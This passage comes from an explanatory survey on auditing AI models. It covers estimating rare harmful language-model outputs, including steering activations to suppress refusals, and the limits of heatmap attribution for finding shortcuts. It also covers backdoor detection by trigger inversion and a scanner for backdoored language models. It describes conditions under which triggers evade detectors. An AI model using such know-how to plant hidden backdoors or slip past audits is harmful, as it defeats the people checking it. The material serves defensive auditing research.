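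That ranking depended partly on a correction. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real auditor would not know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this correction. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no suitable input and returned an estimate of zero, while the recombination method tended to overestimate. Their own method breaks the rare event into easier steps by estimating what share of activations comes within some distance of producing the token, then what share of those comes closer still, and multiplying the shares. Three shares of one in 100, for example, give an estimate of one in a million. These estimates were less biased but more scattered, and a few were far too low. An auditor worried about a catastrophic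 failure may reasonably prefer the recombination method because it tends to err on the high side. All of these results come from models with at most four layers.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling on larger chat models to estimate how often random sampling would produce a harmful answer to a given question. They sampled from an altered model, made by adding a direction to the activations that makes the model less likely to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful questions when it always chose the most likely next token, but when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each question, 74% of the questions received at least one harmful answer. Importance sampling matched the estimates from plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

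They also found that rewording a question can greatly change its risk. For one question about demeaning someone because of their gender, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about five in a trillion of answering harmfully. For the riskiest of 25 paraphrases, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when other users word the same request differently.

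Angell and colleagues' method requires access to the model's weights. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search over completions that, in its simplest form, works through a standard programming interface. Liu and colleagues sample only from the original model but pause at intervals. They copy unfinished answers that seem likely to turn out badly, drop some of the others, and adjust how much each answer counts to keep the estimate unbiased. For an event with a probability of about one in 80,000, the better versions' estimates averaged close to the true rate over 40 runs, but the spread between runs was larger than the estimate. The best version still needed about half as many samples as plain sampling.

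### Extrapolating from the tail

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use a small test to forecast failures across a large number of queries, even if the test produced none. They use each query's elicitation probability, P, which is the chance that the model misbehaves when given that query. P is more informative than a single answer, which shows only whether the model misbehaved. Even if every answer in a test was harmless, the values of P show how close the model came to misbehaving.

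The researchers convert each P into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln P), which rises with P. They then use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. It implies, under fairly general conditions, that the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called Gumbel, for which the top scores lie near a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) = aψ + b

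They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line. The highest score among n queries should be near the point where the share is 1/n.

In an invented example, the line gives a score of −2 for the top one in 100 queries and −1.5 for the top one in 1,000. Each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5, so the top one in 100,000 should score −0.5. These three scores correspond to failure probabilities of 0.06%, 1.1% and 19%. A developer who tested 1,000 queries once each would probably not see the riskiest one fail, but should expect 100,000 queries in wider use to include one that fails about one time in five.

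Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. To save computing, they usually took P to be the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. When they forecast the riskiest of 90,000 queries from 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over all test sizes, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, some must have missed by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

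A fixed sentence is a poor proxy for all the ways to give harmful instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and counted those containing a telling keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

The experiments never extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude, and the test queries always came from the same distribution as the later ones, which would not be true if users adapted their queries to the model. The forecast also works only if the line continues smoothly beyond the test. If a model has a backdoor and only the exact trigger raises P, the ten highest scores from queries without the trigger may not indicate what happens when it is present.

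### Recognising the flaw

All these numbers hold only if whoever reads the outputs recognises the flaw. Nobody can read 3 million answers, so auditors usually have a language model judge them. Suppose the judge catches 90% of flawed answers and wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000. If the flaw occurs in one answer in a million, auditors now need about 3.3 million tests for a 95% chance of catching at least one case. The false alarms are a more serious problem, because the judge would raise about 3,300 of them in those tests and only about three correct alarms.

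An imperfect judge also makes slight shifts harder to detect. If it misclassifies a tenth of answers in either direction, a rise from 50% to 52% looks like a rise to only 51.6%, and the number of answers needed per group increases from 9,800 to about 15,300.

More tests can compensate for a judge that sometimes misses a flaw, but not for one that never detects it. GPT-4o's expert testers, for example, never named its flattery. Williams and colleagues report that their automated audit would have caught calculator hacking before release, but they consider this limited evidence because it concerns a single, fairly common behaviour.

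An auditor may also change the definition of a flaw after collecting samples. Liu and colleagues estimated the rate of toxic stories and then lowered the threshold for "toxic", which made the true rate over six times higher. Two methods that sampled from distributions tailored to the original definition underestimated the new rate by about 60%. Most versions of their own method, which samples from the original model, stayed within about 2% of the true rate.

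In the hiring study, Karvonen and Marks counted the models' yes and no decisions, so they didn't need a judge of this kind to recognise bias in any single answer. However, they had to decide in advance to vary race and gender.

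## Which image shortcuts do attribution methods show, and which do they miss?

Behavioural tests measure how often a model fails, but the tester has to choose what to vary. With image attribution, the auditor instead computes a heatmap for an ordinary picture to see which regions the answer depended on. This may reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Whether it does depends on the cue and on which pictures the auditor inspects.

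### How to compute a heatmap

Let f(x) be the model's score for one class, such as "malignant", on an image with pixel values x₁, x₂ and so on. The simplest heatmap is the gradient, which shows how fast the score changes as each pixel changes, |∂f/∂xᵢ|. Gradients of deep networks tend to look noisy, so a variant called SmoothGrad averages them over many copies of the image with random noise added.

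A gradient can miss a pixel that the model relies on. Suppose the score rises as one pixel brightens from 0 to 0.5 and then stays flat. At a brightness of 1 the gradient is zero, although the score would fall if the pixel went black. *Integrated gradients* avoids this by moving from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, to the actual image and adding up the gradients on the way:

creditᵢ = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dα

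The pixel in the example now gets credit for the whole rise. The credits for all pixels add up to f(x) − f(x̄), so the method divides the score among them. But with a black baseline, any pixel that is black in the image equals its baseline and gets zero credit, whatever the model does with it. A solid black ring around a lesion would therefore get no credit.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* passes the score backwards through the network, one layer at a time. In its basic form, each neuron divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed to its activation. If a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 4.5 and 1.5. The process gives a relevance score to every neuron along the way as well as to the pixels, so an auditor can study the internal scores as well as the heatmap.

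Three other methods appear in the studies below. Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but drops negative signals at each neuron on the way back through the network. Grad-CAM uses a late layer that still has a coarse grid of positions. The layer has many channels, each of which responds to one pattern at every position. Grad-CAM weights each channel by its average gradient, adds them up, and enlarges the result to the size of the image. RISE needs no access to the network's interior. It hides random parts of the image thousands of times and averages the masks, weighting each by the model's confidence in the class when that mask is applied.

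Some of these maps depend little on what the model has learned. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues replaced the weights of a trained image network with random ones, starting with the layers nearest the output. The maps from guided backpropagation and several variants of relevance propagation barely changed as those layers were randomized, so these maps can hardly reveal a shortcut that the layers had learned.

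### The same credit on a patch and on a whole image

The area of a cue has a large effect on how bright it looks in an attribution map. Take a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the credit of pixel i against a black baseline is wᵢxᵢ. Suppose a cue adds 10 to the score and its pixels share the credit equally. If the cue is a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, each of its 400 pixels gets 10/400, or 0.025. If it covers a whole image of 224 by 224 pixels, each of the 50,176 pixels gets 10/50,176, or about 0.0002, so a pixel in the patch is about 125 times as bright.

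Suppose the image also contains a lesion of 5,000 pixels that contributes 5 to the score, or 0.001 per pixel. If the cue is confined to a patch, each patch pixel gets 25 times as much credit as a lesion pixel. If the cue is spread across the image, each lesion pixel gets a credit of 0.0012 and every other pixel gets 0.0002, so the heatmap shows a bright lesion on a dark background. It looks like the heatmap of a sound model, even though the cue contributes twice as much as the lesion. An auditor who outlined the lesion and added up the credit would find 60% of it outside the outline. This would be a good reason to suspect a shortcut, but it would not show whether the cue was brightness, noise or something else.

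### When the auditor knows the cue, and when not

Attribution methods can reveal a cue even when it covers most of an image. Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs on pictures in which every bird had a sky behind it and every dog a bamboo forest. When shown backgrounds without animals, the network labelled 97% of them with the animal they had been paired with. The researchers computed heatmaps with 15 attribution methods and compared them with a mask that puts all the credit on the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and against a more lenient mask all 15 scored at least 0.78. The background stops where the animal begins, which gives the heatmap a shape that a person can recognise.

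People did not always act on what the maps showed. In the same study, 54 participants played quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model. The median ratings for a model with a background shortcut were 2, 2 and 3 with heatmaps from three methods, compared with 4, 4 and 3 for a normal model. Most participants noted that the highlighted region was not the one they expected, yet some recommended the model anyway. Participants rejected a model trained on wrong labels more firmly, but mainly because they could see its predictions were wrong.

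The researchers in that experiment knew which cue they had planted and looked at pictures containing it. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) then asked whether the methods help someone who does not know the cue. They trained networks to judge age group from hand X-rays, arthritis severity from knee X-rays, and dog breed from photographs. In each training set, they gave one class a cue: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur applied only to the background.

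A network's *spurious score* showed whether it had learned the shortcut. The score was the share of images that switched to the cue's class when the cue was added, among images that originally lacked the cue and that the network had not assigned to that class. Networks with a score above 0.85 counted as shortcut models. A normal model had to score below 0.1 for every class and all three cues.

The study then compares heatmaps in three ways, again by structural similarity. The *known cue* test compares the shortcut model's map of an image containing the cue with a mask of the cue, so a high value is good. The *unknown cue* test compares the shortcut model's map with a normal model's map on images without the cue. A high value is bad, because the auditor would notice nothing odd. The *false alarm* test compares a normal model's map of images containing the cue with the shortcut model's map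 or the mask, and high values are again bad. The ranges below cover three tasks and four methods: gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

| Comparison | Hospital tag | Background blur |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue | 0.47–0.88 | 0.13–0.35 |
| Unknown cue | 0.32–0.75 | 0.22–0.71 |
| False alarm, against the shortcut model's map | 0.45–0.73 | 0.33–0.73 |
| False alarm, against the mask | 0.41–0.81 | Not given |

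The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. By that scale, the methods usually found a tag in images that had one, and results for the stripes were similar. They mostly failed to find the blur, even when it was there and the researchers knew where to look.

The blur was confined to the background, the same region in which the sky and the bamboo had shown up clearly, so a lack of location does not explain this result. A more likely reason is that blurring removes detail and leaves few edges or textures for a map to highlight. The figures for blur are less reliable than those for the tag. Another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on the hand X-rays, and the paper does not explain the difference.

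False alarms are a more serious problem. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map matched the mask of the tag at 0.76 for a normal model and 0.71 for the shortcut model, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that a model relies on the tag. If a map highlights the tag, the auditor can find out whether the model relies on it by adding the tag to other images and counting how many predictions change. The researchers had used the same test to tell the normal and shortcut models apart.

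The researchers conclude that the maps give no clear warning of the unknown cue, though the similarity scores are ambiguous. Guided backpropagation produced fairly similar maps for the two models (0.64 to 0.75 with the tag), as expected of a method that hardly depends on the upper layers. The other three methods scored only 0.32 to 0.42, so their maps did differ. But any two separately trained networks may differ that much, and without scores for pairs of normal models, we cannot tell whether the shortcut contributed to the difference.

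### Do the highlighted pixels matter?

A heatmap can also highlight pixels that the model does not use. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, tested for this on maps of silicon wafers, small images that show each working or defective chip as a dot. The model's task is to name the pattern of defects. The researchers erased pixels from brightest to dimmest on the heatmap and tracked the model's confidence in its original answer. If the highlighted pixels matter, confidence drops sharply early on, so its average over the whole process is low.

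For two conventional image networks, Grad-CAM did no better than erasing pixels in random order. Grad-CAM averaged 0.486 on one network, against 0.498 for random order, and 0.544 on the other, against 0.508. The first network's maps had nearly the same bright blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. An auditor who saw only the maps could easily have taken the blob as a sign of a shortcut in that corner, like a hospital tag.

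RISE found particular pixels that the networks responded to, with averages between 0.091 and 0.130 for all four networks in the study. A transformer did better than the conventional networks with its own kind of map, attention rollout, which multiplies the attention shares of successive layers to estimate how much information from each part of the image reaches the final decision. Rollout scored 0.221, against 0.480 for a random order. On defects scattered over the whole wafer, the rollout maps did not trace the defective chips, yet erasing the highlighted pixels still lowered the model's confidence quickly. So even a map that passes the test may not show a person what a diffuse pattern looks like.

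The erasing test also has weaknesses. When Jia and colleagues blurred the pixels instead of setting them to zero, attention rollout went from best among the networks' own methods to nearly worst. On photographs of manufactured objects, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM for the three networks that used it. The transformer's maps overlapped best with the true defects in those photographs but came last among the networks' own methods in the erasing test. A map that highlights the right object may therefore not show what the network based its decision on.

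### Naming the cue in advance

Adebayo and colleagues also tested a method that works with named properties instead of pixels. The auditor trains a linear probe for some property, such as the presence of a hospital tag, on the activations of one layer. The probe's weights form a direction h, which researchers call a *concept activation vector*. Since a probe alone cannot show that the model uses the property, a procedure called TCAV computes

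∇f(a) · h

for many images, where a stands for the activations and f for the class score. The result is positive if a small step along h would raise the score. The TCAV score is the share of images for which it is positive, so 0.5 means no consistent influence.

TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps. It had difficulty detecting the blur even when they tested for it. TCAV did not reveal a shortcut that was missing from the tested properties. Its scores for the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect did not differ detectably between shortcut models and normal ones.

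The third kind of explanation in the study ranks training images by how strongly each influenced a given prediction. For an X-ray with a tag, a shortcut model's top-ranked training images include more tagged ones. But the auditor has to start from a tagged X-ray and notice what the top-ranked images have in common.

Two hundred people then used these explanations to judge dog-breed models, again on a scale from 1 (definitely not recommend) to 5. About half of them had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers told one group about possible shortcuts and left the other uninformed. The median ratings were:

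| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Shortcut model, not told | Shortcut model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only participants who knew about the possible cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the shortcut model. No uninformed group rejected it, although heatmaps lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, the middle of the scale. Informed participants who saw only predictions still rated it 4.

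### No place in the image, or no image with the cue

These failures have two causes, which call for different remedies. First, a heatmap can't locate a cue that isn't confined to one region of the image. In the brightened chest X-rays of Pahde and colleagues, for example, every pixel carries the cue. Second, the auditor may have no image that contains the cue. A hospital tag occupies a small and obvious region, but a heatmap of an untagged X-ray has no tag to highlight. Background blur fits neither description, which suggests that the method also needs something to highlight, even when the cue has a location and the auditor has an image containing it.

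In practice, networks sometimes learn cues that have no clear location in the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a 2019 network for detecting hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner. Pahde and colleagues cite networks for detecting pneumonia that had learned to recognise which hospital system an X-ray came from, because pneumonia was more common in some hospitals than in others. A scanner may leave a printed mark in a corner of the image, or only a slight difference in contrast or grain across the whole image.

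The lack of suitable images is partly a sampling problem, so the 3/p rule for rare flaws applies, with p as the share of images that contain the cue. In the skin archive where about 41% of images show a coloured patch, six randomly chosen heatmaps give a 95% chance of including at least one. In the version where only 184 of 25,331 images carry the label "band-aid", the auditor needs about 410 heatmaps for the same chance. If the cue is a planted trigger that only an attacker would add, ordinary images won't contain it, however many the auditor checks.

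Examining more images would not help an auditor find a cue that has no specific location in the image. The auditor needs a method that compares whole attribution maps or one that does not rely on pixels.

### A signal that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the conclusion that explanations give no warning of an unknown cue. They replaced the human reader with a classifier and tested three cues: a small square in one corner, a vertical stripe, and random noise added to every pixel. For each cue, they trained 100 shortcut models and 100 clean models to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 models of each kind and tested how well it could identify which explanations of the remaining 60 models came from shortcut models. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy,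 so a score of 50% is no better than chance.

With integrated gradients on flat shapes, the classifier was right in 80% of cases for the square, 83% for the stripe and 72% for the noise. On a second dataset, of three-dimensional scenes, it scored about 99% or more for all three. On images that had no cue and belonged to classes unrelated to the cue, it still scored 59% to 69% for the flat shapes and at least 98% for the scenes. But the researchers saw nothing in the maps for those images that would alert a person.

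The result also shows that the earlier measure, structural similarity, can be high even when maps differ systematically. On the three-dimensional scenes, the maps of shortcut and clean models for images without the cue had a structural similarity of 0.81 to 0.85, which Adebayo and colleagues would call high. The classifier still told these maps apart almost perfectly.

Noise on every pixel reduced the classifier's accuracy less than the linear example might suggest, perhaps partly because a classifier can add up faint differences over many pixels. If each pixel's credit contains independent random error of the same size, the error in a sum over n pixels grows only with √n. The advantage of the 20-by-20 patch over the whole image then shrinks from 125 to √125, or about 11. A person looking at the map compares bright and dark spots, and so gains little from adding up pixels.

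However, the classifier was trained on 70 models known to have the same shortcut it then had to detect in new models, an advantage no real auditor has. Its accuracy shows that integrated gradients responded in some consistent way to the shortcut, and perhaps also to other side effects of training on altered images. It does not give an auditor a way to find a cue that nobody has planted before. Cardozo and colleagues see their result as a reason to develop methods that can extract the hidden information.

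### Clustering many heatmaps

*Spectral relevance analysis* is an older method for finding patterns that nobody would notice in a single heatmap. The auditor computes heatmaps for all images of one class, measures how much each pair differs, and uses an algorithm to group them. For example, most images of melanoma should yield similar heatmaps. A small group far from the rest may share a cue, so a person inspects the images in that group to check. According to Pahde and colleagues, this is how researchers discovered that an image classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's watermark.

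When applied to pixels, the technique works only if the cue is in about the same position in each image. Suppose a model relies on a ruler in four-pixel images. If the ruler is in the first pixel of one image and the last pixel of another, the maps are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). Their cosine similarity, a common measure of how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, is zero, so the algorithm finds no similarity between the two images.

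Relevance propagation can avoid this problem because it also assigns relevance to the channels inside the network. For each channel, the auditor keeps only the highest relevance at any position, so the resulting list records what the model found but not where. Suppose one channel responds to rulers and another to lesions. Both pictures might then give the list (1, 0.2), with a cosine similarity of 1, wherever the ruler lies.

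Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions on a network that classifies skin lesions. They had added a black microscope ring to a fifth of the melanoma images. The ring surrounds the picture in the same way each time, and the images with it formed a cluster even when the researchers compared pixels. Images with rulers, which were in the data from the start, were scattered among the others in the pixel version and formed a cluster only when the researchers compared internal relevances.

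The chest X-rays are a harder test because no shared region sets the brightened ones apart. Grouping the X-rays by internal relevances still produced a distinct cluster of brightened X-rays. Looking at a single X-ray, an auditor could hardly tell an artificial shift in brightness from an ordinary difference in exposure, but the shift is much easier to spot when a group of brightened X-rays is beside a group of normal ones.

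The researchers also grouped channels instead of images, placing two channels close together if the model relied on them for the same pictures. On this map of concepts, rulers and band-aids stood out in the skin data, but brightness was almost invisible, even though it had been plain when comparing images. No channel was an obvious outlier, and it was hard to tell that brightness was the common feature even from the pictures for which the relevant channels mattered most.

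Searching for outliers can also miss a common shortcut, because the affected samples are not outliers. Pahde and colleagues took half of the heart recordings with a certain diagnosis and inserted static noise into the first second of one channel. The affected recordings grouped together, but within the main mass of data. A related method, which describes the model's typical strategies instead of looking for odd ones, found a strategy that was based on the noise and covered half of the test recordings. In all these cases, a person still had to judge whether a group reflected a shortcut or a rare but valid sign of disease. The researchers also knew what they had planted, which makes a cluster much easier to interpret.

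### From a few examples to a direction

Once an auditor has some examples of a suspected cue from a cluster, they can use them to compute a concept activation vector and search for more. An image's score is h · a, the sum of its activations a weighted by the vector h. Pahde and colleagues rank all images by this score, have a person check the top-ranked ones and correct the labels, and then recompute the vector. The highest-scoring images included some with rulers or pacemakers that earlier annotators had missed.

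They compared this with using the single neuron that performed best on separate data. The score is how often a method ranks a random image with the cue above a random image without it, so chance is 50%. In an early layer of one network, the best neuron for brightness scored 56%, while the vector was right almost every time. Brightness was therefore spread over every pixel of the image and over many neurons of that layer, but a single direction was enough to detect it. Adding up many weak responses helped much less in the last layers of the same network, where the best neuron already reached 97% for brightness.

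The vector also usually scored much higher than the best single neuron on average precision, which is 1 if every image with the cue ranks above every image without it. For band-aids in the same network, the vector scored 0.98 or more at every layer tested, while the best neuron never exceeded 0.44. But for artificial timestamps in images of the gut, a single neuron in the last convolutional layer scored 0.83, and the vector scored 0.43. The best layer also varied from cue to cue, and an auditor without labelled examples has no direct way to choose it.

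If a cue occupies a specific area of the image, the vector can also be used to locate it. The auditor propagates the score h · a backwards instead of the class score, which produces a heatmap for that cue alone. In the best case, 74% of the relevance for the timestamp fell inside its true area. The vector for brightness detected that cue almost perfectly, but the researchers consider brightness impossible to localize in the image and give no such figure for it.

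All of this requires examples that somebody has recognised as belonging together. Adebayo and colleagues tried to do without them, with a method that cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as candidate concepts. It isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the images they tested and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

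## Does a backdoor become harder to find when its trigger is spread out?

Ordinary inputs don't contain a backdoor's trigger, so an auditor using trigger inversion chooses an answer and searches for a change to the input that makes the model give that answer. If one small change works on almost every input, it is probably a trigger.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that the US intelligence services' research agency ran to study backdoors. They call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew. The main alternative, searching for statistical anomalies in the weights, is faster but much less effective on large models.

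### A search for small patches

Neural Cleanse, an early inversion method for image classifiers, describes a possible trigger with a mask m and a pattern t. For each pixel, the mask has a value between 0 and 1 and the pattern has a colour. An image x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × t

so the pattern replaces the image wherever the mask is 1 and leaves it unchanged wherever the mask is 0. For each class y, the method adjusts m and t to make

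loss(f(x′), y) + λ × (sum of m)

as small as possible over a set of clean images. The loss falls as the model f assigns more of the altered images to class y, and λ determines how heavily the size of the mask counts. Without this penalty, the search could paint a picture of class y over the whole image, which would work on a sound model too.

A planted trigger puts an upper limit on the mask. If a patch of 16 pixels sends every image to class y, the search needs a mask of at most 16 pixels for that class, while the other classes usually need far more. The method therefore looks for a class whose mask is unusually small. It takes the median mask size, then the median distance of all the sizes from that value (the median absolute deviation, or MAD), and computes

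anomaly index = |mask size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. A class with a small mask and an index above 2 counts as backdoored.

Suppose a model has five classes whose masks cover 15, 80, 90, 100 and 110 pixels. The median is 90, the distances from it are 75, 10, 0, 10 and 20, and their median is 10. The first class has an index of 75/14.8, or 5.1, so the method flags it. If the trigger were larger and the smallest mask covered 65 pixels, the index would be 25/14.8, or 1.7, and the model would pass.

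Neural Cleanse reports this failure on images of traffic signs. The trigger was a white square, and detection failed once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels in a 32 by 32 image, about a fifth of the area. The limit was 18% of the image for handwritten digits and 39% for a face recognition model with 1,283 classes, where forcing the model to output a class without a backdoor takes a larger change to the image.

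The rule can also miss a backdoor with small triggers if they affect many classes. When the developers planted separate triggers for more than eight of the 43 traffic signs, the small masks no longer stood out from the rest. Only the comparison between classes failed; the search still recovered the correct trigger for every affected class.

Neural Cleanse can fail even when the trigger is small. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes tests of the method on deeper networks with a small, simple trigger. The method gave the wrong verdict for every combination of network and dataset except one, and the recovered trigger looked less like the planted one as the networks became more complex.

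### Triggers that change the whole image

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) compared inversion methods on four kinds of trigger. For each kind, they trained 20 backdoored networks to sort small photographs into ten classes. The table shows how many of the 20 each method detected.

| Trigger | K-arm | ABS | Search in activations |
|---|---|---|---|
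| Fixed patch | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Filter over the whole image | 0 | 13 | 18 |
| Slight warping of the image | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Pattern that differs for each image | 2 | 3 | 19 |

K-arm, like Neural Cleanse, searches for a fixed patch. It found every patch backdoor and none of the filter backdoors. The range of outputs cannot explain this difference, because every backdoor in the table forces a single class. The last row shows that area does not fully explain it either, since there is no single patch to find when the pattern changes from image to image, however small each pattern is.

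ABS did better on filters, although it also searches for changes to pixels. According to *BEAGLE* (2023), ABS favours changes that strongly activate a few neurons that an earlier analysis marked as suspicious. So a trigger diffused across the image may still leave a localized trace inside the network.

Wang and colleagues' method, shown in the last column, relies on such traces. Because a trigger has to work whatever else the image shows, they reasoned that it must push some neurons to nearly the same values in every image. Plots of backdoored networks' activations supported this. The method trains a small network to alter images while searching for a mask over the last convolutional layer's activations. The altered images must stay close to the originals, the activations under the mask must vary little between images, and the mask may cover only about 5% of the activations. If the result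 forces the chosen class in more than 80% of cases, the method reports a backdoor.

The size limit thus applies mainly to activations instead of pixels, so a filter can change every pixel and still satisfy it. The method raised one false alarm among 20 clean networks in each comparison, while K-arm and ABS raised none. Its average accuracy was about 95% when it searched the last convolutional layer but 87% at the ninth, so an auditor also has to choose a suitable layer. On networks trained to defeat it, accuracy fell to 65%.

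Other researchers have relaxed the assumption that a trigger is a patch. *UNICORN* (2023) describes triggers more generally, and the triggers it recovers make the model predict the target class more often than those from four earlier methods, including Neural Cleanse and K-arm. But *BEAGLE* warns that an inversion method suited to one kind of trigger may fail on another. An auditor who doesn't know which kind of trigger to expect cannot choose the right method in advance.

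### Can people recognise the trigger?

An inversion method can find a pattern that makes the model output the backdoor's target class but means nothing to a person. This may be enough to reject the model, but the auditor can't learn from the pattern what to avoid or correct. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) therefore tested whether people could identify the trigger from the tools' output in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*.

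The researchers planted 12 backdoors in a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four responded to a patch, such as a smiley face or a strawberry, that covered about 8% of the image. Another four responded to a style, for which the researchers redrew the entire photograph in a texture such as jellybeans or elephant skin. The remaining four responded to an ordinary object that happened to be in the photograph. For instance, a fork made the network answer "cicada".

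The researchers first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained a patch trigger, an advantage an auditor would not normally have. They measured how closely each method's attribution map matched the patch's area. Most methods did little or no better than a simple edge detector, which does not use the network. Only occlusion, which hides one region at a time and records how the output changes, beat it consistently. The researchers did not test attribution on style or object triggers.

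Nine feature synthesis methods were then tested without any images of the trigger. Feature synthesis creates an image, or a patch to insert into one, that drives the network towards a chosen class. Trigger inversion is one form of it. For each method, 100 people looked at ten of the resulting pictures per backdoor and tried to identify the trigger from eight options. The table gives the average share of correct answers over the four triggers of each type.

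| Pictures shown | Patch | Style | Object |
|---|---|---|---|
| TABOR, a successor of Neural Cleanse | 20% | 27% | 9% |
| Best single method overall | 51% | 12% | 80% |
| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% |
| Guessing | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Casper and colleagues conclude that feature synthesis is more useful than attribution for this task. The two were not scored on the same measure, because the attribution test measured overlap with a patch and the synthesis test measured human answers. Still, synthesis helped people identify many triggers they had never seen, while most attribution maps failed to highlight a trigger that was in the image.

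The style triggers forced the target class in 82% to 100% of cases, about as often as the patches, so weak backdoors do not explain the poor results for styles. The object triggers succeeded in only 31% to 43% of cases. The form of the question does not explain the gap between patches and styles either, because the options were pictures in both cases. For objects the options were words, which may have made those questions easier.

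The tools are probably part of the difficulty. Several look for a patch to insert, so they cannot produce a change of style over the whole image. For the style backdoors, the researchers let TABOR alter the whole image, and it did better on styles than on patches. Using its pictures, 45% of people recognised the jellybeans, but only 3% recognised the wood grain. When people saw the pictures from all nine methods, they did worse than chance on styles, perhaps because the other tools had produced misleading objects. TABOR's 27% on styles is still low, though, and four styles are too few to show how much a better tool could help.

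A real auditor also has no list of eight options. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest that provided no such list for four secret triggers in the same network. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant, and two of the five entries identified all four. One of them, TextCAVs, converts words into concept activation vectors, so the auditor needs no example images. It ranks a long list of words by how much more sensitive the backdoored network is to each one than a normal network is.

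The other successful entry synthesised patches and set a new record on the original multiple-choice questions. But all four secret triggers were objects, and according to the report, style triggers "remain elusive".

### A scanner for language models

Inversion is harder for text than for images because the search can change a pixel's colour in tiny steps but has to replace tokens whole. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers. The auditor also has no short list of classes to try, since the hidden behaviour could be almost any text.

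*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-step scanner that avoids most of this search by making the model reproduce some of its own training data. The scanner needs access to the weights but no examples of the trigger or the behaviour it causes.

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting tokens that normally come just before a user's message. The model continues with text that resembles messages and answers from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token, to obtain varied texts. Backdoored models reproduced the examples with the trigger more exactly than the clean ones, and the trigger appeared in roughly 40% to 95% of the texts, depending on the model and task.

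2. It removes duplicates, groups texts that share short sequences of characters, and looks for strings that recur within a group. It keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of the group, joins those that overlap, and passes on the strings from the largest group.

3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, places each in front of a few ordinary prompts, and computes a score:

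score = γA + δH + ζD

A is the average attention the prompt's tokens give to the candidate. It tends to be low for a trigger, whose tokens attend mainly to one another. H is the entropy of the model's predictions, −Σ pₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the probability of token k. It is 0 if one token is certain and about 2.1 if eight tokens are equally likely, so a trigger that forces a fixed reply brings it close to 0. Small corrections exclude candidates that merely end the answer or make it repeat one token. D is the average log-probability of the answer the model gives without the candidate, scaled by the size of the vocabulary. A trigger makes this ordinary answer unlikely, so D is strongly negative. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

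4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of these candidates. If at least one candidate changes the behaviour enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

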